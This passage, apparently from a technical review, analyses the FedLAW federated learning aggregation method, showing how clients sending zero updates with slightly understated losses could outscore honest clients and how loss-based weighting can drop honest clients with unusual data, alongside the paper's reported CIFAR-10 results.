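4. It sets the lowest weights to zero, limits the others to a maximum, and takes the real step with the new weights.

FedLAW's guarantee assumes that no malicious update has a larger norm than the largest honest one, a condition the server can approximately enforce by clipping updates. Every small-norm attack meets this assumption, so the guarantee covers all-zero updates and reversed gradients with small norms.

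In step 3, client i's weight changes in proportion to its score, η⟨gᵢ, v⟩ − fᵢ, where η is the step size, v is the weighted average gradient at the trial model and fᵢ is the loss the client reports. A zero vector has zero inner product with v, so its score is −fᵢ. When honest clients send similar gradients, close to g, an honest client's score is higher than that of a zero vector by about η‖g‖², and higher than that of a reversed gradient −εg by about (1 + ε)η‖g‖². The server will then tend to drop the attackers, provided they report honest losses.

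But attackers can report any loss. With η = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 1, an attacker that sends zeros and understates its loss by more than 0.1 scores higher than an honest client. Once ‖g‖ has fallen to 0.1, understating it by more than 0.001 is enough. FedLAW's first safeguard discards clients with implausibly low losses, but such a small difference would rarely look implausible. The paper also argues that attackers who avoid the penalty for disagreement can do little harm. This is largely true of zeros when honest clients have similar data, because zeros only slow training. In the paper's test of understated losses, attackers still lost their weight, though later than usual. But those attackers sent gradients that conflicted with the honest ones, which makes them easier to detect than zeros.

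Relying on losses also disadvantages honest clients with unusual data. FedLAW chooses weights that make the weighted loss small, which favours clients whose data the model already fits. In the running example, a client's loss is half its squared gradient norm, so ranking clients by loss gives the same order as ranking them by norm. If both attackers send zeros and report the lowest honest loss, and the server selects clients by their current scores, it drops the two minority clients once θ falls below 5. It then averages six majority updates and two zeros, and the model ends at θ = 0, as it does with the one-sided norm filter.

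The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its error limit grows with the differences between clients' losses. At θ = 2.5, with a step size of 0.1, those differences alone bring the limit to about 19, far more than any gradient in the example. In the paper's experiments, the measured differences were very small, even with very uneven data.

Those experiments used 200 clients, up to 40% of them attackers, and covered five attacks, including reversed gradients and wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under wrong labels with moderately uneven data, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. Under reversed gradients with very uneven data, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2%. These averages over five runs suggest that losses and directions together can identify attackers even when clients differ greatly, although none of the five attacks sent zeros.
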